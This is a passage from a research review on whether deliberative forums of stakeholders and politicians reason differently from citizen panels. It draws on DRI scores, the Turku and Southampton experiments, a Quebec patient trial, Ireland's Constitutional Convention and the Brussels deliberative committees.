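| Anna and Ben | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Anna and Carla | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The average gap falls from 0.47 to 0.07, so the DRI rises from 0.07 to 0.87. Anna and Carla still disagree completely, but the score improves because Ben's policy ranking now fits Ben's views on the issue. If Carla had copied Anna's ranking of the options without changing her mind about the statements, the score would have dropped below zero.

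A twelve-person citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, showed a similar pattern. Most members already agreed on protecting the forest and the reef, but misleading claims from both environmental and pro-development campaigners had divided them over the road. The group favoured upgrading the road at first, but after deliberation a strong majority favoured closing it, and the group's DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Members' views on the underlying statements had changed relatively little, so a survey of those views alone would have missed most of the change.

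The index depends heavily on who writes the survey. Niemeyer and Veri warn that vague statements can inflate the first score, and that irrelevant or missing ones can lower it. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), which explores automating the writing of statements, stresses that the lists must cover every participant's considerations and preferences. On a stakeholder panel, an interest group that helped draft the statements could influence the measurement as well as the discussion.

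Random answers also score above zero. In simulations reported in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026), they averaged about 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. These figures don't apply directly to the method above, because the simulations correlate answers across respondents instead of comparing pairs of people. But random answers would score above zero under the pairwise method too, at roughly 0.15 with 30 statements and five options, and roughly 0.4 with ten options.

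Giving the same group the same survey before and after deliberation avoids much of this trouble. Veri also proposes a correction that discounts pairs of correlations close to zero. In five real panels, this correction lowered scores by at most 0.09 and did not change the conclusions about improvement. A free software package, documented in *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri 2026), includes another check. It shuffles the links between members' considerations and their policy preferences thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data.

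### Results from 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI for 19 forums, 17 of them citizen panels. The score rose in 16, and the average gain across all 19 was about 0.14. Two control groups that only filled in the surveys changed by −0.12 and +0.02, so the gains probably don't come from answering the same questions twice. But only 387 of the 722 participants provided usable surveys, and people who complete both surveys may be more engaged than those who don't.

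"Group building", meaning activities at the start that prepare members to work together, best explained the differences between forums. In the 11 forums where members worked out their own rules for discussion, scores rose by 0.20 on average, or 0.17 without the Bloomfield Track jury. In the other eight, where organisers, for instance, only made introductions or explained the rules, the average gain was 0.06. Group building seemed to help most on complex issues. Members' age, sex and education made little difference, and longer forums didn't do better.

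The idea that people deliberate better when their advice has real influence got only mixed support. Influence had no clear effect by itself, and on complex questions greater influence was associated with lower scores. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that members start to behave strategically when they can influence a decision. If so, this is a particular worry for stakeholder panels, whose members are there to do just that. With so few forums, though, it is hard to separate the effects of different design features.

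The two remaining forums were made up of stakeholders, and each can be compared with a citizen panel on the same topic. One pair was part of a forestry project called Forest ERA. The other pair, in Western Australia, discussed biobanks, which store human tissue and data for research.

| Forum | DRI before | DRI after | Change | Members analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest ERA, citizens | 0.36 | 0.50 | +0.13 | 12 of 12 |
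| Forest ERA, stakeholders | 0.41 | 0.48 | +0.08 | 12 of 86 |
| Biobank, citizens | 0.21 | 0.50 | +0.29 | 10 of 15 |
| Biobank, stakeholders | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.07 | 16 of 26 |

In both pairs, the stakeholders scored higher at the start and the citizens scored higher at the end. That fits the theory that delegates arrive with well-developed views and then defend them. The forestry comparison is weak because the analysis includes only 12 of the 86 stakeholders and the citizens had more group building. The biobank comparison is better because both panels had the same level of group building and lasted four days, but it compares one group of ten people with one group of sixteen. The stakeholders' change was not statistically significant in either comparison. Niemeyer and colleagues say they can point to the citizens' advantage only "very provisionally".

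### Automated coding

Reading and scoring transcripts by hand takes so long that researchers have been trying to automate it for years. Gold and colleagues developed VisArgue, a system that looks for linguistic signs of reasoning such as "because", "if" and "but". They applied it to the public mediation over Stuttgart 21, a disputed railway project in southern Germany. Supporters and opponents of the project were about as polite as the mediator, and both sides often gave reasons with their conclusions. Looking for words like "because" can identify where someone offered a reason, but not whether the reason was good.

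Newer systems use language models. Flechtner describes AQuA, a 2024 system that automates DQI scoring with models trained on human coding and validated against it. Raw agreement with human coders can overstate how well such a system works. At Europolis, coders put 80% of speeches in the middle category for respect, neither disrespectful nor explicitly respectful, so a program that gave every speech that score would agree with them 80% of the time. Researchers therefore need to correct for chance agreement. A comparison of panels also needs separate agreement figures for delegates and citizens, because a program might make more errors with one group's way of talking than with the other's.

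Agreement between several language models is even weaker evidence. Flechtner cites a 2026 paper by Song, Zheng and Xu, who found that models acting as judges can agree on superficial features while missing the substance.

Flechtner analysed 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones on procedure, but their DRI gains were small and came mainly on tractable questions, less on ethically contested ones. The agents also started with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Flechtner notes that research on human groups has also found polite procedure without matching gains in understanding, so a stakeholder panel or a citizen panel could earn a high DQI score without its members having learned much from one another.

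### Which measures cover both kinds of panel

The DRI is the only one of these instruments with before-and-after scores for both stakeholders (28 people) and citizens (22 people) on the same topic. Most other uses of the DRI involve only citizens. For example, *Fostering Reasoning in the Politically Disengaged* (Veri 2024) applied it to three Swiss citizen panels on climate change.

Bächtiger and colleagues list uses of the DQI in parliaments, citizen panels and experiments, but none in a stakeholder panel. Parliamentary scores are an imperfect substitute because politicians are usually freer than stakeholder delegates to change position. There are VisArgue results for the two sides of the Stuttgart dispute, but none for a citizen panel. The Finnish research on whether people notice their own opinion changes covered only citizens.

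When researchers have no transcripts or surveys, they sometimes code a panel's written report, which shows little about how members reached their conclusions. Most studies that compare delegates with citizens therefore have to use survey data for the citizens and another kind of evidence for the delegates, such as whether they signed an agreement.

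## Experiments that change who sits in the group

A more direct way to test whether membership matters is to give several groups the same question and briefing and vary only who takes part. Trials in Finland and Quebec did this with random assignment, and a project in England tried something similar without random assignment. The Finnish and English organisers added politicians to groups of citizens, and the Quebec researchers added patients to groups of health professionals. None of the three studies included delegates from interest groups.

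### Councillors in half the groups

In 2020 the city council of Turku, in Finland, was working on a new master plan for the city centre. Researchers and the city invited a random sample of 12,000 residents to discuss transport there, and 171 took part and were paid €50 each. They were better educated than the general public. All received the same briefing by post. It set out three scenarios for moving towards carbon-neutral transport, from small changes to big ones. The pandemic then forced the organisers to hold the discussions online.

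The researchers randomly assigned the residents to 21 small groups. Ten groups contained only citizens, 87 in total. The other eleven contained 84 citizens and 21 councillors, so councillors made up about a fifth of the members. Each mixed group had two councillors from different parties, except for one group with a single councillor. The parties chose whom to send, and most councillors had volunteered because they were interested in traffic and planning.

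*Can politicians and citizens deliberate together?* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2022) surveyed participants before and after the discussion. The citizens' opinions changed, but the study found no difference between groups with and without councillors. The councillors' presence didn't make citizens rate the discussion as worse or less inclusive either. A companion chapter by Värttö, Jäske and colleagues, *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public*, found that the presence of politicians had no effect on learning, although 77% of the citizens in mixed groups agreed that the councillors had helped them understand the topic.

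These results are evidence against the fear that politicians will turn a citizen panel into a party debate. They provide much less evidence on whether politicians are open to persuasion, because the main comparison was between citizens who met councillors and citizens who didn't. In *Kaksisuuntainen katu* ("Two-way street"), Värttö, Jäske and colleagues quote a councillor who said that the councillors had received information as well as given it. That is encouraging, but councillors can learn from residents without changing how they vote.

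The companion chapter also compares ten measures of citizens' attitudes to democracy and to their own political abilities. The table shows the average change on six of them.

| Measure | Scale | Citizens only | With councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for citizen deliberation | 1–4 | +0.49 | +0.44 |
| Trust in parties, parliament, government and politicians | 0–10 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Belief that politicians respond to citizens | 1–4 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
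| Satisfaction with decision-making in Turku | 1–4 | −0.01 | +0.21 |
| Support for giving service users more say | 1–4 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Familiarity with urban planning in Turku | 1–4 | +0.21 | +0.28 |

Värttö and colleagues compared citizens' final scores in groups with and without councillors and found no statistically significant difference on any of the ten measures. However, belief that politicians respond to citizens and satisfaction with the city's decision-making rose only in the groups with councillors. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance alone would produce gaps this large between the two kinds of group's changes about 1% or 2% of the time.

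That evidence is suggestive at best. With ten measures, one or two are fairly likely to show a gap by chance, and the calculation ignores how group members influence one another. The mixed groups also started slightly lower on both measures, so they had a little more room to rise. Still, it is plausible that people think better of politicians after talking with them. Värttö and colleagues point out that this could revive support for representative democracy but also make a panel less critical of the authorities.

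### Could 21 groups have revealed a difference?

Finding no difference is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. People in the same group hear the same speakers, so their answers tend to become more alike. If a tenth of the variation in answers lies between groups, Turku's 171 citizens provide about as much information as 100 people who never met.

Researchers often call a difference of 0.5 standard deviations moderate and one of 0.2 small. On the assumption above, a simple comparison of final answers in Turku had about a 66% chance of detecting a moderate effect and a 16% chance of detecting a small one. If people's first and final answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for their first answers raises these chances to about 91% and 26%.

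The experiment could therefore probably have detected a moderate effect on citizens' average opinions (about 0.8 points on the 0–10 trust scale), but it could easily have missed a small one. An 80% chance of detecting a small effect without adjusting for first answers would have required roughly 170 groups of eight, or more than 1,300 people.

Averages could also hide some of the councillors' influence. Suppose councillors from one party persuade citizens to support restrictions on cars, while councillors from another persuade just as many to oppose them. The average opinion in the mixed groups would then match the average in the citizen groups, even though the councillors had changed many minds. Such cancelling out was more likely because nearly every mixed group included councillors from two parties. Researchers could check for it by testing whether citizens' opinions moved towards those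 of the councillors in their own group.

### Two English assemblies

In 2015 Democracy Matters, a project run by British universities and civil society organisations, compared a citizen panel with a mixed panel. Assembly North in Sheffield had 32 citizens. Assembly South in Southampton had 23 citizens and six councillors, according to the Southern Policy Centre's *Assembly South report* (2016). Both met over two weekends to discuss plans to transfer central government powers to their region.

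After each weekend, the organisers asked members whether anyone in their small group had dominated the discussion so much that others found it hard to contribute. After the first weekend, a third of Assembly South's members said yes, compared with 9% in Assembly North, according to *Sheffield Citizens' Assembly on Devolution* (2018) on Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. In *Democracy Matters* (2016), the project's final report, Flinders, Ghose and colleagues concluded that including politicians lowered the quality of deliberation, at least in the short term.

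Observers in Southampton noticed that citizens often deferred to the councillor at their table on difficult questions about local government. Prosser, Flinders and Jennings (2018), in *Pedagogy and deliberative democracy*, are unsure whether this was domination or a sensible use of expertise. In Sheffield, which had no councillors, members seem to have turned more often to the academic director. Prosser and colleagues see the people teaching the assembly as another possible source of domination. This fits the theoretical prediction that citizens will depend more on whoever runs the panel when there are no partisans beside them.

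The gap between the assemblies had narrowed by the end of the second weekend, as reports of domination had fallen significantly in Southampton and risen to 19% in Sheffield. The Southampton organisers had rearranged the small groups to limit domination, the facilitators had gained experience and the citizens had grown more confident. Two of the six councillors were also absent. Any of these could explain the fall, so we can't conclude from it that citizens simply get used to politicians.

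Even the first weekend's gap involves very few people, about ten members of Assembly South (a third) and three of Assembly North (9%). Members sat in groups of six to eight, and everyone in a group was judging the same conversation, so one domineering person at each of two tables could account for all ten reports.

The greater problem is that the organisers did not randomly assign people to the two assemblies. They recruited people near Sheffield for one and people near Southampton for the other, and the two regions were considering different plans. The assemblies also differed in leadership. In one, the main facilitator directed the members, while in the other, the main facilitator mostly supported the table facilitators. One chair's provocative style also angered members. With only one assembly of each kind, no statistical method can separate the effect of the councillors from that of the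 other differences.

Self-selection may have affected the results too. The organisers wanted 15 councillors in Southampton, and 14 had said they would come, but only six did. Those six may have been unusually keen on the project or unusually keen to talk. The citizens weren't typical either. In Sheffield, 94% of them had voted in that year's general election, compared with 66% of the national electorate. If the Southampton citizens were similar, less politically engaged people might have deferred to the councillors even more.

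Better facilitation might have reduced the problem. Student volunteers ran the small groups in both assemblies, and one had to deal with a member who tried to take over the table. University College London's *Enabling and Grounding the Growth of Citizens’ Assemblies in the UK* reports that professional facilitators made discussions better at a later assembly on Brexit. At Ireland's Constitutional Convention, where a third of the members were politicians, surveys found that the politicians did not generally dominate.

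Members' own ratings can also miss problems. Everyone in Assembly North said they had plenty of opportunity to express their opinions, but note-takers and facilitators put the figure nearer 75%. The favourable ratings in Turku came from participants too, so they don't rule out subtler deference.

The councillors in Southampton don't appear to have steered the assembly towards the plan that local leaders had submitted to central government. The members split evenly on whether they would vote for it, and their top priority was integrating health and social care, which the plan didn't include. However, unlike several delegates from the same industry, the six councillors had no common position to defend. They came from four parties and five local authorities, and the councils had not ratified the plan.

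### Patients beside professionals

*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in six Quebec communities that had to decide how to improve care for chronic diseases. Participants chose priorities from a list of 37 indicators of the quality of care. In some communities, selected at random, professionals chose the priorities without patients. In the others, patients were consulted in writing, and then patients and professionals deliberated together. The trial included 89 professionals and 83 patients with chronic diseases.

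Professionals working alone put more emphasis on the technical quality of care for individual diseases. When patients joined them, the priorities shifted towards access to primary care, support for self-care, patients' say in clinical decisions and links with community organisations. Involving patients increased agreement between patients' and professionals' priorities by 41% (95% confidence interval 12% to 58%). Patients and professionals influenced each other, so at least some professionals changed their priorities after hearing from patients.

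The shift is large, but six communities is a very small sample. They can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even the most lopsided result possible in favour of the communities with patients would occur by chance one time in 20. The effect also combines the written consultation with the joint meetings. Patients might have had much of their influence before the meetings, in which case a commissioner could get a similar result from a good survey.

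Involving patients raised the cost of the process by 17%, and reaching agreement took 10% longer. Patients changed the priorities, but professionals said they were about as willing to use the chosen indicators in communities that involved patients as in those that did not. They may not act on those intentions.

The contrast with Turku may be due more to the task than to the participants. Chronically ill patients know what it is like to wait for an appointment or manage a disease at home, and professionals may not have given those experiences much weight. Turku's councillors were discussing streets that the other residents also used, after everyone had read the same briefing. New members, whether citizens or partisans, should have more influence when they bring knowledge that the group lacks.

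### From councillors and doctors to delegates

Neither the councillors nor the health professionals had the kind of mandate that theorists expect to make delegates rigid. A doctor who changes their mind about the best indicator doesn't need permission from a medical association. The councillors belonged to parties, but local politicians are less professionalized and less prominent than national ones. Värttö and colleagues suggest that Turku's citizens may not have seen the councillors as very different from themselves. The bargaining experiments that Druckman pooled tested the effect of representing a group, but mostly with role-players in short negotiations.

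Timing could matter as much as the type of member. Värttö and colleagues recommend holding a mixed panel before the parties announce their positions, so that politicians are freer to respond to what they hear. This fits the accountability experiments, in which people who had already committed themselves were more defensive. The advice would be hard to follow with a trade association or campaign group that has argued for the same policy for years. A mixed panel might therefore work well with uncommitted councillors but badly with committed delegates, even under the same rules.

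The politicians were also in a clear minority in both Turku and Southampton. Two councillors among eight citizens can't outvote them and may have reason to be polite, whereas delegates who made up half of a group could form alliances or block a recommendation. Grönlund and colleagues limit their conclusion about politicians accordingly.

Facilitation may also hide differences that would appear in a less structured meeting. Grönlund and Setälä's review of research on citizen panels, in *Deliberative mini-publics*, describes two Finnish experiments in which groups of like-minded people did not become more extreme. The experiment on the future of the Swedish language suggests that discussion rules and a facilitator can prevent this shift. The Turku groups also had written rules, so their results are a better guide to a well-run panel than to an advisory committee whose members have to manage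 their own arguments.

The meetings were also short. Grönlund and Setälä report that a citizens' assembly typically lasts 20 to 30 days, spread over a series of weekends, and some stakeholder bodies sit for years. Over such periods, delegates and citizens might come to trust one another, or delegates might learn which citizens they can win over. A single event can't show which is more likely. Meeting online is probably a smaller problem, since Grönlund and Setälä find that opinion changes and knowledge gains are largely similar online and face to face.

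An experiment with real delegates could borrow much of Turku's design. Researchers could recruit existing delegates and randomly decide which citizens meet them. They could also form some groups entirely of delegates, with the same briefing and facilitators. To test openness, they would need to ask delegates in confidence for their personal views before and after the discussion, and compare those answers with how they vote.

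## Surveys inside Ireland's Constitutional Convention and later mixed forums

Ireland's Constitutional Convention ran for more than a year, far longer than the Finnish and English experiments, and its recommendations could lead to a referendum. Some of its 33 politicians were senior national figures. It therefore gives better evidence of how politicians behave when something is at stake than a weekend with local councillors does. But nobody ran a second convention with citizens alone, so there is no direct way to tell what the 66 citizens would have concluded without the politicians.

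### How the Convention worked

The Irish government set up the Convention in late 2012. Saintraint and Suiter, in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives*, describe its mixed membership as a compromise between the two governing parties, Fine Gael and Labour, which had campaigned on different plans for political reform. Parties chose their own politicians. Fine Gael's whip picked from volunteers, while Labour's members of parliament voted. Twenty-nine of the politicians came from the Irish parliament, in proportion to party strength, and four from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

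The government also set eight topics, including same-sex marriage, blasphemy, the voting age and the electoral system. Members later added parliamentary reform and economic, social and cultural rights. Most topics got a single weekend or less. Members heard experts in public and then talked in private at tables of about eight. Citizens and politicians sat together at each table with a trained facilitator and a note-taker, and the organisers reshuffled the tables for each meeting. Members voted by secret ballot, so no party could check whether its politicians had followed the party line.

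*The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) tested three worries about the politicians in the Convention: that they would dominate the discussions, that those who joined would lean in one political direction, and that they would distort the results. Three of the four researchers had advised the Convention. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (Courant, 2021) points out that most research on the Irish assemblies comes from people who helped to organise or promote them. Courant had no such role, and he interviewed 44 people, including participants and organisers.

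In one of those interviews, Farrell described how the citizens were recruited. A polling company went door to door with quotas, and he said it "took shortcuts". Some members already knew each other, two were a couple from the same household, and three or four were his own students.

### Did the politicians dominate?

Farrell and colleagues surveyed members at the end of eight weekends, and between 57% and 75% responded each time. In 14% of the citizens' answers and 9% of the politicians', members said that some participants had tended to dominate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures are well below the third of members who reported domination after the first weekend of the mixed assembly in Southampton.

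The question did not ask who had dominated, so some of the citizens may have had other citizens in mind. But agreement was highest on the subjects that politicians know most about and have the most to lose from. It was 15% and 16% on the two weekends about the electoral system and 20% on the weekend about parliamentary reform, compared with 6% to 12% on the others. Several of the nine citizens interviewed also remembered politicians being more prominent on technical issues, although most were positive about them. One said, "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up."

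Note-takers also put a tick beside a member's name for each contribution at the tables, logging 560 by citizens and 356 by politicians. Farrell and colleagues conclude that politicians spoke "slightly" more than citizens. They give shares of 61% for citizens and 39% for politicians and say these allow for the number of seats, but these are the raw shares. Dividing by seats gives about 8.5 contributions for each citizen and 10.8 for each politician, so politicians spoke 27% more often, which is a bit more than "slightly" but too little to call domination.

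The true gap may be larger, because politicians missed more sessions than citizens did and alternates did not always fill their seats. Politicians held 33% of the seats but gave 23% of the answers to the domination question. If politicians made up the same share of those present as of those who answered, each politician present spoke about twice as often as each citizen. That estimate is probably too high, since some politicians may have attended but skipped the survey.

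The log contains only 916 contributions from 99 seats over eight weekends, or 1.2 per seat per weekend. People sitting at a small table for hours must have spoken more than that, so the note-takers probably recorded only part of the discussion. They also counted a murmur of agreement the same as a long speech. The log covers only the private tables, not the public sessions, where politicians usually spoke first.

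Farrell and colleagues suggest that time helped because the two groups got used to each other. One politician later told parliament that a citizen had stood up at the first meeting and asked people not to let the politicians do all the talking, but that friendships had since formed at every table. This explanation is plausible, but the weekly figures show complaints rising and falling with the topic rather than declining steadily.

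### Which politicians joined

Since the politicians were not a random sample, a group with an agenda could have volunteered to steer the Convention. To check, Farrell and colleagues used a survey of candidates in the 2011 general election, taken before the Convention existed. They combined 19 questions into a scale where higher scores are more conservative. The 13 Convention members who had answered the survey averaged 4.23, and 69 other elected politicians averaged 5.03.

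A gap of 0.8 is small on this scale, where party averages run from −9.7 for the United Left Alliance to 8.8 for Fianna Fáil. Farrell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.25, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if ideology were unrelated to who joined. A standard two-sided test on their published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.65. With either p-value, the comparison is weak evidence of a liberal bias.

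A second comparison was between the politicians who attended on a given weekend and those who were absent. Politicians could send alternates, and 52 members of the Irish parliament attended at some point. Those present were more liberal than those absent, with a p-value of 0.058. This means that if the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The researchers make the common mistake of reading it as 94% certainty that the difference is real.

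The result depends on at most 16 members and alternates with ideology scores. Only three of them were alternates, but they were liberal enough to pull the group's average down from 4.23 to 3.21. The article doesn't state whether it counted the same person again for each weekend attended. If it did, the result is based on even fewer people. A modest liberal lean is quite possible, particularly as same-sex marriage was on the agenda, but 16 people are too few to establish it.

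Farrell and colleagues recommend choosing politicians by lot, as well as citizens. That would be a sensible precaution even without proof of bias, although a party might then be less willing to defend what its members agreed to.

### Whose opinions changed

Members also said at the start and end of each weekend whether they favoured the proposed change. Of those who began opposed, 30% ended in favour, while 6% of those who began in favour ended opposed. Far more members began in favour than opposed, so the published percentages correspond to 22 switches towards change and 16 away from it among 334 pairs of answers. In total, 11% of answers changed, and the net shift towards change was six answers, or 2%.

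The table gives the numbers behind each topic, worked out from the percentages that Farrell and colleagues published.

| Proposed change | Citizens in favour at start | Politicians in favour at start | Opponents who switched | Supporters who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove offence of blasphemy | 27 of 34 | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 34 |
| Change electoral system | 17 of 24 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 11 | 5 of 20 |
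| Amend article on women in the home | 39 of 41 | 12 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 51 |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 34 of 45 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 11 | 2 of 40 |
| Lower voting age | 19 of 38 | 12 of 17 | 3 of 24 | 2 of 31 |
| Give emigrants a vote | 29 of 38 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 36 |
| Increase women's role in politics | 34 of 39 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 49 |

The researchers' main evidence that politicians affected a result comes from the debates on electoral reform. Sitting politicians can lose their seats under a new voting system, and this was the only topic on which most of the politicians who answered were opposed at the start. Opinion moved towards the politicians' view during the debates. Farrell and colleagues write that members went from favouring reform to opposing it, but in their figures a smaller majority still favoured it, 17 of 31, down from 20.

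That is a net shift of three people. If each of the seven who switched had chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time. Opinion on blasphemy also moved by three people against change, although citizens and politicians had started with almost identical views and no politician's seat depended on it. The article doesn't report whether the people who switched on electoral reform were citizens or politicians, so some may have been politicians who adopted their colleagues' view.

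A further survey after the Convention reached 49 of its 75 citizen members and 31 of the 52 politicians from the Irish parliament. After adjusting for age, sex and topic, politicians were about nine percentage points more likely than citizens to favour a change (p = 0.038). On the electoral system, they were about 14 points less likely to favour one. Compared with their views on blasphemy, that reversal had a p-value of 0.064. These figures come from 503 answers by only 80 people, and the article mentions no correction for correlation between answers from the same person.

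Citizens seem to have had interests of their own. They were less keen than politicians on extending the vote to younger people and emigrants, and Farrell and colleagues point out that both reforms would dilute the power of existing voters. A lottery keeps out people whose careers are at stake, but those it selects still have something to lose.

Differences of opinion between the citizens and the politicians don't show that one group influenced the other. Testing for influence would have required some citizens to consider the same proposals without politicians. The closest comparisons are the citizen-only assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, which all proposed a new system. This hints that the politicians made a difference in Ireland, but those assemblies spent months on electoral reform alone, while Ireland's Convention spent two weekends on it,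 and each place started with a different voting system.

The surveys also cannot show whether politicians were less open to persuasion than citizens. The published figures on switching combine the two groups. Politicians account for only 75 of the 334 pairs of answers, and on three topics every politician who answered was already in favour, so there was little chance to observe any of them being persuaded.

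One clear attempt at influence happened outside the table discussions, where a survey question about who dominated the conversation could easily miss it. A citizen told Courant that senators had put printed leaflets on the tables before a discussion of whether to abolish their own chamber. Interested parties were supposed to submit material in advance, and nobody had prepared leaflets for the other side.

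### Why later Irish assemblies left politicians out

The next national assembly, from 2016 to 2018, had 99 citizens and no politicians. The government gave no official reason for leaving politicians out. Courant found no sign that it was reacting to problems at the Convention, which both citizen and politician members had praised. The main topic was abortion, and most politicians were afraid of losing votes whichever side they took. One politician told Courant that some voters would choose a candidate on that issue alone.

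Some complaints about domination remained even without politicians. Suiter, in *Embedding Deliberation in the Political Process*, reports that members were generally satisfied with their chances to speak, but on some weekends were a little less positive about whether anyone had tried to dominate. So some of the domination that Convention members reported would probably have occurred in a group made up only of citizens.

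Courant watched every session of the new assembly and thought that its organisers had more control than the Convention's. The Convention's members had voted to consider a voting age of 16 when the government had asked about 17. At the new assembly, the chair, a former Supreme Court judge, ran stricter meetings, and expert lectures often cut into discussion time. During the session on climate change, she and the expert advisers rejected most of the changes that citizens proposed to the ballot paper. "They have too much power on the ballot," one member said of the advisers. Courant puts much of this down to the chair's legal background and the tension over abortion, so the absence of politicians may have had little to do with it. But theory predicts that a citizen-only panel will depend more on its organisers.

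In 2017 the assembly voted by 64% to legalise abortion. A special parliamentary committee then studied its report and also recommended a referendum, which passed in 2018 with 66.4% in favour. According to Suiter, some politicians who had been firmly against abortion said the evidence had changed their minds. These were public statements, and nobody has measured how many politicians changed their views. Still, the case suggests that politicians can take a citizen panel's work seriously without sitting on it.

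Later governments mostly kept to the citizen-only format. By the spring of 2023, when Saintraint and Suiter interviewed 13 politicians, three successive governments had used assemblies, on topics including gender equality, biodiversity loss and drug use. The politicians described assemblies as a convenient way to settle or postpone disagreements within a coalition. An assembly on biodiversity, for instance, allowed the two large parties to acknowledge the issue without making a firm policy commitment to the Greens. Several interviewees thought that politicians abdicated responsibility when they handed over difficult questions. Even when politicians are not members of an assembly, they can still choose its topic and decide how to respond to its conclusions.

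### Does a seat for politicians lead to action?

The best argument for mixed panels is that politicians who have helped to write a recommendation are more likely to act on it. Its supporters usually point to Canada. The assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario excluded politicians, and the main parties were then able to defeat both proposals by staying silent in the referendum campaigns. British Columbia's proposal got 58% of the vote when it needed 60%, and Ontario's got 37%.

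Ireland's Convention did better. The government accepted its proposal for a referendum on same-sex marriage, which passed in 2015, and voters removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution in 2018. Parliament adopted most of the Convention's recommendations on parliamentary reform. But voters heavily rejected a proposal to let people stand for president at 21 instead of 35, on the same day as the marriage referendum. The government postponed a promised referendum on the voting age and rejected both recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights, one of the two topics members had chosen themselves.

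Courant concludes that adding politicians to a panel doesn't guarantee that its recommendations will be adopted, and the abortion referendum shows that a panel can have a major effect without politicians as members. The 2016 assembly's record was just as uneven. Its work on climate change contributed to a parliamentary motion and a government plan, but its reports on referendums and fixed-term parliaments had received no response when Courant wrote.

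Courant also doubts that there is an "Irish model" to export. The Irish assemblies differed in membership, agenda and control over their own work. Ireland can't change its constitution without a referendum, so its politicians have an unusual reason to find out beforehand what a cross-section of voters thinks. Courant suspects that many admirers praise the assemblies mainly because they approve of same-sex marriage and legal abortion, both of which he favoured himself. It is unclear whether these admirers would have called the process a success if it had recommended the opposite.

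Courant thinks a panel that mixes politicians and citizens will work only under certain conditions. Politicians should be in a minority, and the panel should follow the rules of a citizen panel, not a parliament. It should have a chair whom both groups respect and facilitators who are alert to domination. Votes should be secret, and the topic shouldn't divide the parties sharply or threaten politicians' own interests. These conditions are sensible, but they come mostly from one convention that met most of them at once, so we can't tell from it which are necessary.

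### The mixed committees in Brussels

Belgium has gone further than Ireland in making such panels permanent. The Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' (2026) comparison of eight institutionalised mechanisms in Europe included Belgium but not Ireland. In December 2019 the parliament of the Brussels region changed its rules to allow "deliberative committees" of citizens and members of parliament, as Reuchamps describes in *Belgium's experiment in permanent forms of deliberative democracy*. The Green party Ecolo, which proposed the committees, took the idea partly from Ireland's Convention.

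Each committee has 36 to 45 citizens chosen by lot and 12 to 15 members of the parliamentary committee responsible for the topic. They meet for four days, hear experts and write recommendations together. The first five committees dealt with 5G mobile networks, homelessness, the role of citizens in a crisis, biodiversity and work-linked training.

Voting is the biggest difference from Ireland. Belgium's constitution doesn't allow citizens to cast binding votes in parliament, so they vote in secret and their vote is advisory, while the politicians' public vote decides the outcome. A legal note published by the Parlement francophone bruxellois (2023), the parliament for French-speaking residents of Brussels, calls this an imbalance that the rules only slightly correct.

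Simon and Vrydagh (2023), in *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy*, interviewed eight politicians and six officials, practitioners and others involved in the committees. No interviewee called the committees a failure, and politicians valued talking to citizens outside an election campaign. But some politicians influenced the discussions disproportionately because they knew more about the subject and had more practice in debate. Simon and Vrydagh found it hard to tell how far the recommendations were the citizens' own ideas.

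They also observed that once voting began, politicians who had worked with citizens at the tables voted along party lines in the plenary room and argued at length over the wording. The theory of delegation predicts this pattern. Keeping politicians in a minority evidently wasn't enough to prevent this, since they made up only about a quarter of a Brussels committee, compared with a third of Ireland's Convention. Secret ballots may have given Irish politicians more freedom, but nobody can check how they voted.

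The biodiversity committee came under more direct pressure. Its citizens wanted to recommend protecting the Friche de Josaphat, a natural site in Brussels whose future was politically sensitive. Socialist politicians pressed the head of the team running the process to tell participants that no recommendation could mention the site. The team refused. Simon and Vrydagh see this as a risk of placing a panel inside parliament, where politicians can try to steer it without persuading any of the participants.

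Official evaluations were more positive. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Deliberative Committees*, 95% of the politicians said citizens had contributed to effective and constructive discussions, and 82% of the citizens felt they understood the political system better. Neither figure measures who influenced the recommendations. Simon and Vrydagh's evidence also has a gap, since they list no citizens among their interviewees.

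It isn't clear that taking part in the committees has made Brussels politicians more committed to citizen participation. The rules require a follow-up to agreed recommendations, but Simon and Vrydagh thought it too early to judge the effect on policy. Rangoni (2024) interviewed twelve French-speaking members of the Brussels parliament between October 2023 and February 2024 and asked how politicians' views of participation could stay the same, or even become more distrustful, as the committees became established. Twelve interviews can't establish a trend, but they count against the assumption that politicians who sit with citizens will become their allies.

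Simon and Vrydagh suggest that politicians might instead help to organise a panel or speak at its hearings, leaving the citizens to deliberate by themselves. Democracy Technologies suggests a less drastic remedy, based on the mixed committee in Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking southern region. Citizens would have time to talk without the politicians before they all meet. This would also help researchers, who could survey the citizens before and after the politicians joined them.

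## Paired cases: the same kind of question put to different panels

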